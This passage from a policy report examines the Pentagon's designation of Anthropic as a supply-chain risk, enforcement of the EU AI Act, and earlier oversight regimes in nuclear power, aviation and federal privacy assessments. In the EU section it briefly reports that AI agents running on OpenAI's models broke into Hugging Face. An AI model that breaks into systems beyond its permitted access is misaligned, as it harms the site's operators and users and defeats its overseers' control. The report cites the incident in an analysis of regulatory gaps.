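The department had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August the district court in San Francisco ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. The judge held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misapplied the statute. By then the government had backed away from its claim about Anthropic's access to deployed models, because the company had no such access. It had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had asked to approve operations. The government based that charge on a meeting where, by Michael's account, the company offered to consider exceptions to its limits if officials called in real time.

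On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the second designation, upholding it by two votes to one. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas found that the department had sufficient grounds to treat Claude's continued integration as a national security risk. The same judges had refused in April to suspend the designation. They had weighed a company's financial harm against the danger of judges managing how the military gets AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

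The courts applied different statutes and disagreed about how much deference a Secretary deserves. At the May hearing, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao stressed that AI models are unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If unpredictability alone justified exclusion, the department could exclude every AI company. The designation of Anthropic therefore rests heavily on the department's distrust of the company. The San Francisco judge traced that distrust to Anthropic's criticism of the government, but a Secretary might still reasonably distrust a supplier over its conduct in negotiations.

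Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, called a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the existing ruling leaves in place restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. According to Gold, Trump told Axios around the end of the summer that he no longer saw Anthropic as a national security threat.

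### The June 2026 memorandum

In June 2026, days after signing the order on testing frontier models, Trump issued a memorandum directing the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. The memorandum calls for deeper partnerships with AI companies and tells agencies to protect frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). It gives the NSA something close to a dual mandate, to adopt AI quickly while helping judge which models are dangerous.

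Hegseth has reorganised the department to get autonomous weapons sooner. In the summer he created a single manager for unmanned systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces from several services (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). By early December the project's leaders had set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

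### Military culture or the Secretary's orders

Wilson's theory of mission suggests that officers who see fighting as their real work will guard their freedom to choose weapons and tactics. It also suggests they will resent outside testers who delay a weapon and suppliers who restrict its use, and will prefer buying routes with fewer approvals. But the same culture could favour testing, because soldiers die when rifles jam. A service might therefore test reliability carefully while neglecting harms to other people, such as the misidentification of civilians.

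The services' poor testing before 1983 fits this account, although embarrassment over failing programmes would also explain it. The staff's worry about the faster buying route fits too, but evidence that services had moved weapons onto that route to avoid tests would be much stronger. The department's insistence on "all lawful uses" is what one would expect from an organisation that prizes operational freedom.

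The main problem with a cultural explanation is timing. The services had lived with the test office for four decades, and the department had worked under Anthropic's limits without treating them as a security risk, granting the company a Top Secret facility clearance while the limits applied. A slow-changing culture cannot easily explain why both arrangements broke down within a year. The arrival of a new Secretary can explain it, since he signed the cuts, the AI strategy and the designation. The Pentagon acknowledged to Warren that the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting group, also took part in the internal review of redundancies.

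Culture may still have influenced the orders. The August letter included a question about whether the services or defence companies had helped choose which programmes left the test office's list. If they had, the Secretary's order would have given the services a chance to remove a check they disliked. But military opinion was not uniform. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic, though retired officers are freer to disagree than serving ones.

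The government-wide ban on Anthropic is the clearest case of an order from above. Within days, the Treasury, the State Department, HHS and the VA had stopped using Claude or begun to phase it out, and State officials attributed the instruction to the president ("per POTUS"). These agencies have very different missions, and most had no stake in autonomous weapons.

The NSA's conduct suggests the opposite. In April, while the department was defending the designation in court, news outlets reported that the NSA had begun to use Mythos. The NSA probably had permission, since the White House was holding friendly talks with Anthropic at the time. Even so, the exception went to an agency for which the model was especially useful, because finding software flaws is close to its core work.

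## Who enforces the EU AI Act

A US defense secretary can rewrite the Pentagon's AI rules alone. The European Union's AI Act is harder to change, because the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, must amend it together. But the 27 national governments choose most of the bodies that enforce the Act, and many of them failed to carry it out on time by choosing late. The postponement of some of the rules in 2026 was different, because the legislators changed the Act itself.

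### Who checks what

The Act, in force since August 2024, bans a few uses of AI and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software used in hiring, lending and policing, or safety components of products. It puts separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT.

National market surveillance authorities enforce the Act's rules for AI systems. Their name comes from EU product law, under which such authorities check goods on sale. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, they can demand documents, data sets and source code, order corrections and impose penalties. Anyone can complain to them.

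Companies assess most high-risk systems themselves. Outside testing bodies, often private firms, check some biometric systems and AI in products that already need an outside check. Each country has a notifying authority that approves and monitors these bodies. Companies pay the bodies that test their systems, which gives those bodies some reason to be lenient.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose models. The Act treats the Office and the Commission as the same body. Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand information, get access to models, require changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

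If a Spanish company builds a hiring tool on an OpenAI model, Spain's authority supervises the tool and the AI Office supervises the model. If the Spanish authority cannot get the information it needs about the model, it can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. If OpenAI builds the tool itself, the AI Office supervises both, but the Spanish authority still supervises the employers that use the tool.

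### The August 2025 deadline

Each government had to name at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority by 2 August 2025, and could choose existing bodies or create new ones. The Commission wrote to governments in 2025 urging them to meet the deadline, and it can start legal proceedings against those that miss it. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* reported that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline.

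The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, counted nine countries that had named both kinds of authority by 17 June 2026. Twelve had named one or proposed a law, and six had named none. At most six of the nine met the deadline in full, because the laws of Finland, Italy and Slovenia took effect after it. The Commission's list in spring 2026 had eight national contact points, three of them pending, and left out Denmark and Finland, which the institute counted among its nine.

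Germany's law took effect on 29 July 2026, which brings the total to ten if nothing else has changed since June. Poland's lower house had passed a bill by then. Denmark's status is unclear. The institute reports that a 2025 law named three Danish authorities, but the Danish newspaper B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported in August that Denmark still had no supervisor. Both reports could be right if the 2025 law does not cover duties that began later.

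### Four national choices

| Country | Lead body | Earlier work | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) | Regulating telecoms, energy, post and railways | Law in force |
| Spain | Spanish AI supervisory agency | None; the government created it in 2023 | Supervisor chosen; notifying authority still in a draft law |
| Italy | National Cybersecurity Agency, with the Agency for Digital Italy as notifying authority | Protecting networks; putting public services online | Law in force since October 2025 |
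| Netherlands | Data protection authority and digital infrastructure inspectorate, coordinating ten sector regulators that include both | Privacy; communications networks | Draft law published in April |

Wilson's theory of mission suggests that each body will focus most on problems that resemble its old ones. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, is used to dealing with companies, and its president described it as an "enabler" when it took on the role (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). It advises small firms, offers an online tool that estimates how risky a system is, and is setting up a "sandbox" in which companies can test AI under supervision. The government's bill estimated that the regulator needed 33.2 full-time specialist posts for all its work on the Act (Bundestag, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689*, 2026).

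The regulator has less experience of policing the state, so German legislators created a separate chamber within it for AI used by police, border guards and courts. The final law, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), forbids the chamber to take instructions from anyone. But its three members are the regulator's president and vice-presidents, who also oversee telecoms and energy. Pia Sombetzki of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch had asked for independent and competent oversight of these uses. The German AI industry association welcomed the chamber, expecting it to make enforcement more uniform. The chamber must send its first annual report to parliament by 31 March 2027, which should show whether it has examined any police system.

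Germany's tax offices have more protection. If the regulator suspects that a federal tax authority's AI breaks the Act, it needs the finance ministry's agreement before it can use its enforcement powers. The regulator can set a deadline, but if the ministry has not agreed by then, the case passes to the ministry. The ministry can therefore take over any case against its own tax administration by letting the deadline pass. While the bill was in parliament, a committee extended the arrangement to a public-sector pension fund. Tax secrecy might justify some special procedure, but it does not explain why the ministry should get the case if it does not respond. The ministry benefits from the clause, but the text does not show who asked for it.

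The Bundesrat, which represents the German states in parliament, asked that the network regulator also supervise AI in regulated products. The bill had left that work to existing product authorities, many of them run by the states. The request would have reduced the states' role, so saving money is a more likely motive than protecting their authority. The bill estimated the extra administrative costs at about €49 million a year, of which €33 million would fall on states and municipalities. The final law left the product authorities in charge.

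Spain's agency has no older mission to distract it, but it belongs to the ministry for digital transformation, so its superiors may care more about spreading AI than about policing it. Although Spain started early, its system was still incomplete in June 2026 because it lacked a notifying authority.

Italy's cybersecurity agency will probably notice an AI system that criminals can hack sooner than one that ranks women below men. It may also lack the independence that the Act requires of supervisors. A 2024 study from the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, concluded that Germany's cybersecurity office was not independent enough for the role. The Agency for Digital Italy, whose main work is to get public bodies to use digital services, may want to approve testing bodies quickly.

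The Dutch plan uses existing expertise, since a financial regulator already understands credit scoring. But a complaint may have to pass between several offices, which Pressman and Wildavsky's work on joint action predicts will cause delays. Ireland had named 15 authorities by September 2025, so the number of bodies involved does not explain why the Dutch are late.

### The data protection authorities' claim

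In a July 2024 statement, the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, asked governments to have those authorities supervise high-risk AI in policing, border control, courts and elections, and act as each country's contact point. It also asked governments to consider them for other high-risk systems that affect people's personal data. France's authority asked for the role too, according to Clyde & Co's *Preparing for enforcement* (2025).

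Data protection authorities had a good case for enforcing the AI Act. EU law already guarantees their independence, which ministries and cybersecurity agencies are not guaranteed. They have investigated software that profiles people, and most of the sensitive AI systems use personal data. Companies would also deal with one regulator instead of two.

The Bertelsmann study found the idea of having data protection authorities enforce the Act promising at first sight but rejected it for Germany. The federal data protection commissioner would have supervised private companies' AI while state commissioners kept supervising most of the same companies' data, so the work would still have been split. The study also warned of a conflict of interest. Testing a hiring tool for bias, for example, can require data on applicants' ethnicity or health, which a data protection authority normally tries to keep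 employers from collecting. The argument for these authorities is also much weaker for AI in lifts or machines, which may use no personal data.

The data protection authorities stood to gain powers and staff, so their claim was partly self-interested, but that does not make their arguments wrong. Governments mostly turned them down. According to the institute's tracker, 21 countries had made or proposed at least one choice by June 2026. Nine of them had picked a communications regulator to lead or coordinate, and only Luxembourg had picked its data protection authority as contact point. The Netherlands gives its data protection authority a shared coordinating role, and Denmark and Malta give theirs a smaller one.

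Governments may have preferred communications regulators for their knowledge of the technology industry, or because they expected them to be more lenient with companies. The choices alone do not show how much each motive mattered.

Data protection authorities can still see documents about high-risk systems if their country has listed them as protectors of fundamental rights. Under the 2026 amendments, they must request those documents through the market surveillance authority, which has to respond without undue delay. They can go directly to a company where other laws give them that power.

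### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the AI Act, in November 2025. The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to begin. It delayed the rules for uses such as hiring, credit and policing from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

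The sixteen-month delay will leave more systems exempt from the high-risk requirements even after it ends. For example, a company that sells the first unit of a hiring tool to a private employer in November 2027 can keep selling that model without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. Companies that update their software often will lose the exemption sooner, if their updates count as significant.

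The Omnibus weakened some other duties. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, but now they must only support that understanding. Machinery moved to its own safety law, to which the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements by August 2028. But legislators also banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

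The regulation's preamble attributes the delay mainly to technical standards and national authorities not being ready on time. It mentions consultations with "stakeholders" but does not name them. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, had signed an open letter asking for a two-year pause.

Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following official standards, but the bodies writing them missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 only one standard, on quality management, had come out, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). If the compliance deadline had not been postponed, companies in most countries would have had to comply in August 2026 without standards to follow or a fully organised national system to ask.

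The second reason cited for the delay was that some governments had failed to name their authorities, and those governments helped pass the law that granted it. This may teach them that they can change a rule by missing a deadline. But the standards alone would probably have justified a postponement, so the governments' lateness may have made little difference.

The Omnibus also expanded the AI Office's jurisdiction. The amended text, the European Commission's *Article 75*, gives the office sole charge of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines, and of AI systems whose maker, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. National bodies remain responsible for AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and courts, and for AI that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide. A national authority that suspects a breach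 within the office's jurisdiction can ask it to act, and the office must announce within four months what it intends to do, or explain why it will not act.

The Commission gained power from a law it had proposed, as a theory of bureaucratic turf predicts. There is also a good practical reason to give it this power, because 27 national regulators investigating the same chatbot could reach different conclusions.

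### The AI Office's dual mandate

The AI Office is part of the Commission's directorate-general for communications networks, content and technology, which also promotes European AI. The office therefore has a dual mandate to regulate and promote the industry, as nuclear and aviation regulators have had. The Omnibus strengthened both roles by adding enforcement powers and letting the office set up a regulatory sandbox with priority access for smaller companies.

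A dual mandate could make the office lenient in two ways. It might favor European developers, such as France's Mistral, and be stricter with American ones. Or it might be lenient with everybody, because many European start-ups build their products on American models. The best evidence would be how the office treated a European and an American developer that had committed similar breaches. No such pair of cases is public yet.

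The office's first steps do not suggest reluctance to enforce the Act. The Commission adopted procedural rules for its investigations on 20 July 2026, before its powers began, and opened a complaints channel on 31 July for firms that build on general-purpose models. It has since sent its first requests for information to more than 30 model providers, according to GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. A request does not commit the office to much further action, but a company that ignores one risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1 percent of its turnover, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

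Lack of capacity is a clearer problem. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is slightly more than one person for each provider that received a request, and about the size of CAISI, the US testing office, which cannot impose fines. The Omnibus tells the Commission to give the AI Office adequate staff, including enough permanent technical experts, but leaves funding to the EU's budget process.

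Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like after AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) also summarises a New York Times report that the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, which made it unclear whether the AI Office could act. Because this gap is in the Act itself, even a larger and more determined office might have struggled. According to the same report, fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation, and the Commission's leaders had not decided whether to regulate more. If so, any caution in the office may come from the Commission's leaders.

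### Why governments were late

Lack of capacity is a poor explanation for the late national designations. Cyprus, Lithuania and Malta had finished by June 2026, while France and Germany, with far larger administrations, had not. Naming an authority requires a law or a decree but few technical experts. Capacity will matter more once the authorities have high-risk systems to inspect.

Unclear wording does not explain the delay either, because the Act gives an exact date. But the Act leaves governments wide freedom over which bodies to choose, which gave ministries and regions something to argue about. By June 2026 all 27 countries had listed their fundamental-rights bodies, as the Act also required. Those lists mostly gave existing offices an extra right to see documents, so nobody had to lose, whereas choosing a lead supervisor meant disappointing rivals and finding money.

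This pattern looks more like the bargaining between offices that Allison and Halperin described than a deliberate attempt to weaken the Act. Elections probably added to the delay in Germany, where a new government took office in May 2025, three months before the deadline. Its draft law was dated September. Agency drift can hardly be the cause, because in most countries no agency had a mandate yet.

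The postponement of the high-risk rules, by contrast, was partly coalitional drift. The Parliament that passed the Omnibus was elected in June 2024, after its predecessor had approved the Act, and competitiveness had become a bigger concern. The postponement also had a sound practical reason, since the standards were late.

The Omnibus did not change the deadline for naming authorities, so governments that still have none are in breach. The Act's first bans, which cover practices such as certain kinds of manipulation, have applied since February 2025. National authorities should have been able to punish violations from August 2025, but in countries without a supervisor, nobody had the power to do so.

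## Older cases in nuclear power, aviation and privacy

The EU's AI Office must both regulate AI companies and promote them, and many of the EU's AI rules rely on companies to check their own systems. American regulators tried both arrangements decades earlier. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) promoted nuclear power while regulating its safety, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let aircraft makers' employees do much of its certification work. Since 2002, federal agencies have also had to assess their own computer systems for privacy risks, much as they now assess high-impact AI. Historians and auditors have studied the results of all these arrangements.

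### The Atomic Energy Commission's two duties

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to both encourage commercial nuclear power and regulate its safety. The AEC also developed nuclear weapons. It gave regulation less attention and money than weapons or promotion, according to a history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975. The NRC may have some interest in making its predecessor look bad, but its historians also defend the AEC on many points.

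In 1956 a company asked to build an advanced reactor close to Detroit and Toledo. The Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) advisory committee of reactor experts reported that it had too little information to be sure the reactor would not endanger the public. The AEC refused to show the report to Michigan's governor, and offered it to the Joint Committee, which oversaw the AEC in Congress, only if the committee kept it confidential. The AEC then issued a "conditional" construction permit, six days before a groundbreaking ceremony that its chairman had already said he would attend.

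Congressional staff considered splitting the AEC at that time but advised against it, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. Senator Clinton Anderson instead proposed that the AEC publish the expert committee's reports on licensing cases and hold a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC opposed these changes but accepted them because Anderson had attached them to a bill it badly wanted, which offered reactor owners $500 million of government insurance.

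### Emergency cooling

By the late 1960s companies were ordering much larger reactors, and experts realised that a melted core might break through the building meant to contain it. Safety now depended heavily on the emergency cooling system, which floods the core with water if a pipe breaks. The AEC had little experimental evidence that these systems worked. It was building a test reactor in Idaho to find out, but moved money from that project to the fast breeder, a reactor designed to produce more fuel than it uses.

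In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho electrically heated a model core nine inches long, let its cooling water escape, then injected emergency water. Steam pressure blocked the flow, and about 90 percent of the emergency water ran out through the break without reaching the core. A real core is 144 inches long and the model differed from it in other ways, so the tests did not prove that real systems would fail. But nobody had expected this result, and it cast doubt on the calculations the AEC used to predict accidents.

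The AEC tried to keep the results quiet. According to the NRC's short history of nuclear regulation, the agency withheld them even from the Joint Committee, which it was legally required to keep "fully and currently informed". Utilities were pressing for faster licences, and the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, was asking President Nixon to support the breeder. In June 1971 the AEC published interim cooling standards before its own task force had finished studying the problem. The standards would require some plants to run at lower power. But news of the tests got out, and scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared some of the critics' doubts. The AEC then held 135 days of public hearings and announced its final rules in December 1973, with small but important changes.

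Lack of capacity explains some of the AEC's conduct. Between 1965 and 1970 its regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent while their caseload grew by about 600 percent, leaving each employee with nearly five times as many cases. But lack of capacity doesn't explain why the AEC chose to move money out of safety research, or why it didn't tell Congress about a test, which would have taken hardly any staff. Wilson's theory of mission fits better, because the AEC saw building a nuclear industry as its most urgent work. Congress had encouraged this view, and the Joint Committee also wanted the breeder and faster licensing, so in promoting growth the AEC was doing roughly what its overseers asked.

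A court forced the AEC to change before Congress did. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force from January 1970, required agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. The AEC planned to rely on other agencies' assessments, partly because it feared that doing its own would delay licences and divert its overworked staff. In July 1971 a federal appeals court said the AEC's "crabbed interpretation" made a mockery of the law. James Schlesinger, who replaced Seaborg as chairman that summer, decided not to appeal. He told an industry meeting that the AEC would act as a referee and no longer fight the industry's political battles.

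### The split and the new regulator

Opponents of nuclear power wanted to separate promotion from regulation because they did not trust one agency to do both. After the 1973 oil embargo, Nixon wanted a new agency that would license reactors faster. Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act in October 1974, and in January 1975 the NRC took over regulation and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over most of the rest (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The research agency became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

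After the split, officials responsible for developing nuclear power could no longer overrule a safety decision. But the NRC still lacked a good way to learn from small failures. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and the operators misread the situation and sharply reduced the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. The NRC then realised that similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants and that nobody had put the information together. It created an office to review operating data and stationed at least two inspectors at every plant.

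In 1987 a House subcommittee accused the NRC of being too close to the companies it regulated. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had let the owner postpone an inspection largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC had no duty to promote nuclear power by then, but it still considered the finances of the companies it regulated.

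Other critics think the NRC is too cautious. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and the next month he dismissed one of its commissioners. The 1974 Act did much more to protect safety decisions from officials who develop reactors than from a president who wants more reactors.

### Aircraft makers checking their own designs

In 1996 Congress removed the promotion of aviation from the FAA's main duties, so the FAA no longer had a dual mandate like the AEC's when it certified the Boeing 737 MAX two decades later. But it depended on Boeing for much of the work, because Boeing employees carried out parts of the certification on the FAA's behalf under a programme that Congress had mandated.

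This arrangement was reasonable in many ways. Boeing's engineers understood the design better than any outsider, and the FAA could not have checked every calculation. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. US airlines had an excellent safety record, which seemed to show that the system worked.

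Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes a faulty sensor reading led software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. In March 2020 the House Transportation Committee's preliminary report, quoted by Good Morning America, found that Boeing had not classified MCAS as safety-critical. Boeing also played down how new MCAS was, to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training.

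During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training did not. Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents describing the change.

Which features a manufacturer labels critical can matter more than the number of inspectors. Suppose a new aircraft has 100 features. The manufacturer labels ten of them critical, and the regulator examines those ten and a random nine of the rest. If the manufacturer has not labeled a dangerous feature critical, the regulator has a one in ten chance of examining it. Doubling the spot checks would raise the chance only to one in five.

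In the same preliminary report, the House Transportation Committee (2020) pointed to inherent conflicts of interest among the Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf. It also found that FAA managers, influenced by Boeing, had rejected safety concerns raised by their own technical experts. In one case, the experts worried that debris from a failed engine could cut the cables that control the rudder. Lack of capacity may explain why the FAA delegated so much, but it cannot explain why managers overruled experts who had already done the work. The managers could have had sound technical reasons for disagreeing, but Boeing's influence makes that harder to believe.

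The final report on the 737 MAX, written by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic majority, blamed Boeing's engineers and managers as well as "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", according to the committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). The FAA replied that its processes had "consistently produced safe aircraft designs", according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary had concluded in January 2020 that delegation was an effective system. Both committees could be right, since a sound system can still fail when the regulator does not know which decisions to keep for itself.

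In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It kept delegation but changed its terms:

- The FAA must approve each person a manufacturer chooses to act on its behalf.
- The FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates any decision that relies on them.
- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can operate critical flight controls without a command from the pilots.
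- Manufacturers may not interfere with employees doing FAA work, and the Act protects employees who report safety problems.

The disclosure rule addresses MCAS most directly, because manufacturers must now report such a system whatever they call it. The rule against interference is harder to enforce. In 2024, an expert panel required by the Act reported that Boeing's reorganised system still left opportunities for retaliation against employees.

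In 2019 the FAA also took back from Boeing's staff the job of issuing an airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX. In September 2025 it allowed Boeing's staff to resume the job in alternate weeks, which lets the FAA compare its inspections with theirs. Inspecting finished aircraft did not catch every defect. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had not replaced its bolts. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed mainly Boeing but also found the FAA's oversight of production ineffective.

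### Privacy assessments at two departments

The E-Government Act of 2002 requires an agency to write a privacy impact assessment before it develops or buys a system that holds identifiable personal information. OMB's guidance requires the assessment to identify the risks, consider alternatives and explain the final design. Many agencies did not comply. According to OMB, 16 percent of the systems that needed an assessment in 2006 lacked a complete or current one.

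Bamberger and Mulligan (2008), in *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies*, tried to explain why some assessments were much better than others. They compared two departments that planned to put radio chips in travel documents at about the same time. Both worked under the same law and guidance, and neither faced much pressure from Congress, OMB or the courts, so the differences had to come largely from inside the departments. Bamberger and Mulligan studied the published assessments and internal documents obtained through records requests, and interviewed the first privacy officer of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

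| | State Department: electronic passport | DHS: entry and exit forms for foreign visitors |
|---|---|---|
| Information on the chip | The passport's data page and photograph | A number linked to a government database |
| Privacy assessment | Under two pages, with no mention of radio technology | Two documents of eight and 33 pages, setting out threats and countermeasures |
| Person in charge of privacy | An assistant secretary with other duties; the post was later vacant for over a year | A full-time privacy officer who reported to the Secretary |
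| Outcome | After criticism, the department added a shielded cover, a locking code and encryption | DHS dropped the chips in 2007 because they could not show who was carrying the form |

State Department officials discussed "skimming", or secretly reading a chip from a distance, as early as January 2003. The department asked for tests only in February 2005, months after it completed the assessment. That month it proposed a rule that did not require encryption, arguing that the chip held only what anybody could read on the passport's data page. This overlooked that a stranger could read the chip, unlike the page, without holding the passport.

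Bamberger and Mulligan credit DHS's better work to its privacy office, its staff and its outside allies. Congress had created the post of privacy officer in the law that founded DHS. The first person to hold it, Nuala O'Connor Kelly, had been a privacy officer in business and at the Commerce Department. Like the Pentagon's test director, she claimed the right to report directly to Congress, and she resisted attempts by DHS and the White House to edit her office's work. She hired lawyers and technologists and placed privacy officers inside the programmes they monitored. She also persuaded the Secretary to set up an advisory committee of outside experts, and DHS officials had to explain their projects to it.

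The comparison suggests that the office and its staff matter. DHS did the better assessment, even though its security mission might suggest it would care less about privacy than a diplomatic department. It also assessed a system for foreign visitors, although OMB's guidance left that to its discretion. Kelly had the advantage of starting in a new department whose habits had not yet formed.

The advisory committee is a weaker explanation. Both DHS assessments that Bamberger and Mulligan cite date from 2004, but DHS did not announce the committee's first members until February 2005. The committee could have influenced later versions, but it cannot be the reason the first ones were good. DHS also resisted some of the committee's advice. A member wrote on the Cato Institute's website that a draft report criticising radio chips in identity documents had caused "consternation" in parts of DHS that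 planned to use them, and that the committee then put off adopting the report.

Other evidence from the same years is less favorable to DHS. It lacked a compliant assessment for 76 percent of the systems that needed one, so its assessment of the visitor forms was unusual. In 2006 DHS wanted long-range chips in a new border card, and State Department officials advised against them because of the trouble they had with the passport, according to Route Fifty's *State to DHS* (2006). The State Department seems to have learned about this technology from public criticism, even though it had no independent privacy office. But the criticism did not improve the department's paperwork. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2008) told the Senate that most State assessments were still only one or two pages long.

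Bamberger and Mulligan also had a limited view. Mulligan had co-written a technical critique of the electronic passport, and the fullest account of the DHS office came from the woman who had run it. They called their lessons tentative, and events at DHS soon supported that caution. Kelly left, the post stood empty for ten months, and her successor had less experience and weaker ties to privacy professionals. The office became less assertive even though the law had not changed.

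### What later audits found

DHS kept its privacy office, and the department's written privacy rules improved. But the DHS Office of Inspector General's *DHS Privacy Office Needs to Improve Oversight of Department-wide Activities* (2020) found that the office had a comprehensive set of policies and no effective way to make sure the department's agencies followed them. For example, the office could not be sure that agencies had completed and submitted the required assessments.

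GAO's *Privacy* (2022) surveyed 24 agencies and found that many started privacy assessments too late to influence the design of their systems. Most of the senior privacy officials had other main duties, as the State Department's did in 2005. GAO suggested that Congress require a dedicated senior official at every agency, which supports Bamberger and Mulligan's view. But 21 of the 24 agencies also reported trouble getting enough resources, and half did not always know which of their systems held personal data, according to CyberScoop, so even a very independent privacy officer could miss systems that needed assessment.

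Since 2025 DHS has relied on the assessments much less. By about August 2026 it had published only three new ones that year, according to FedScoop's *Secret Service reveals new surveillance system amid slowdown in privacy impact assessments*. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project, citing WIRED, says that DHS approved its face-recognition app, Mobile Fortify, after dismantling its central privacy reviews. According to Biometric Update, staff had filled in only a short screening form, although under DHS policy such an app should get a full assessment. DHS also told staff to label these forms as drafts, which would keep them from the public, and reportedly removed several career privacy officials who objected.

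Lack of capacity might explain fewer assessments, but not the removal of officials who objected to secrecy. The orders seem to have come from the department's leaders. Congress had created the privacy officer's post, but Kelly had been effective because of the Secretary's support, and later leaders could withdraw that support without changing the law.

### Limits of the comparison with AI

The privacy case is the closest to AI, because the rules for federal AI also depend on an assessment that an agency writes about its own system. But a Chief AI Officer must promote AI as well as police it, whereas Kelly's job was only to protect privacy. Bamberger and Mulligan also noticed a conflict in their own advice, because staff who work inside a programme learn about its problems early but may become less willing to criticise it. Software updates make this conflict worse for AI, because a single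 review will soon be out of date.

AI regulators are limited in what they can copy from nuclear power because AI models change faster than reactors. The AEC took nearly three years to go from the cooling tests to a final rule, but many of the reactors affected would run for decades. A developer may replace an AI model within months. Congress's old worry about recruiting staff also applies strongly to a separate AI regulator, because many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that make them, whereas much of the expertise on reactors in the 1950s was already in government.

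Aviation has a large body of technical standards, so a regulator can check whether a manufacturer's employee applied them correctly. Most such standards for AI do not exist yet. Delegation is therefore riskier than in aviation, because an AI company's staff would decide what counts as safe as well as whether a model meets that standard. But a government office of 30 people that insisted on checking everything itself would examine very few models.

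Congress changed aviation law after two highly visible crashes. An AI system that wrongly rejects job applicants or benefit claims may do a lot of harm without any single event that prompts an inquiry. Visibility also affects which cases historians study. The AEC and the 737 MAX are famous because something went wrong, and fewer books cover agencies that have combined promotion and regulation without a scandal, so the famous cases can show how such arrangements fail but not how often they do.

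## What the cases share and where they differ

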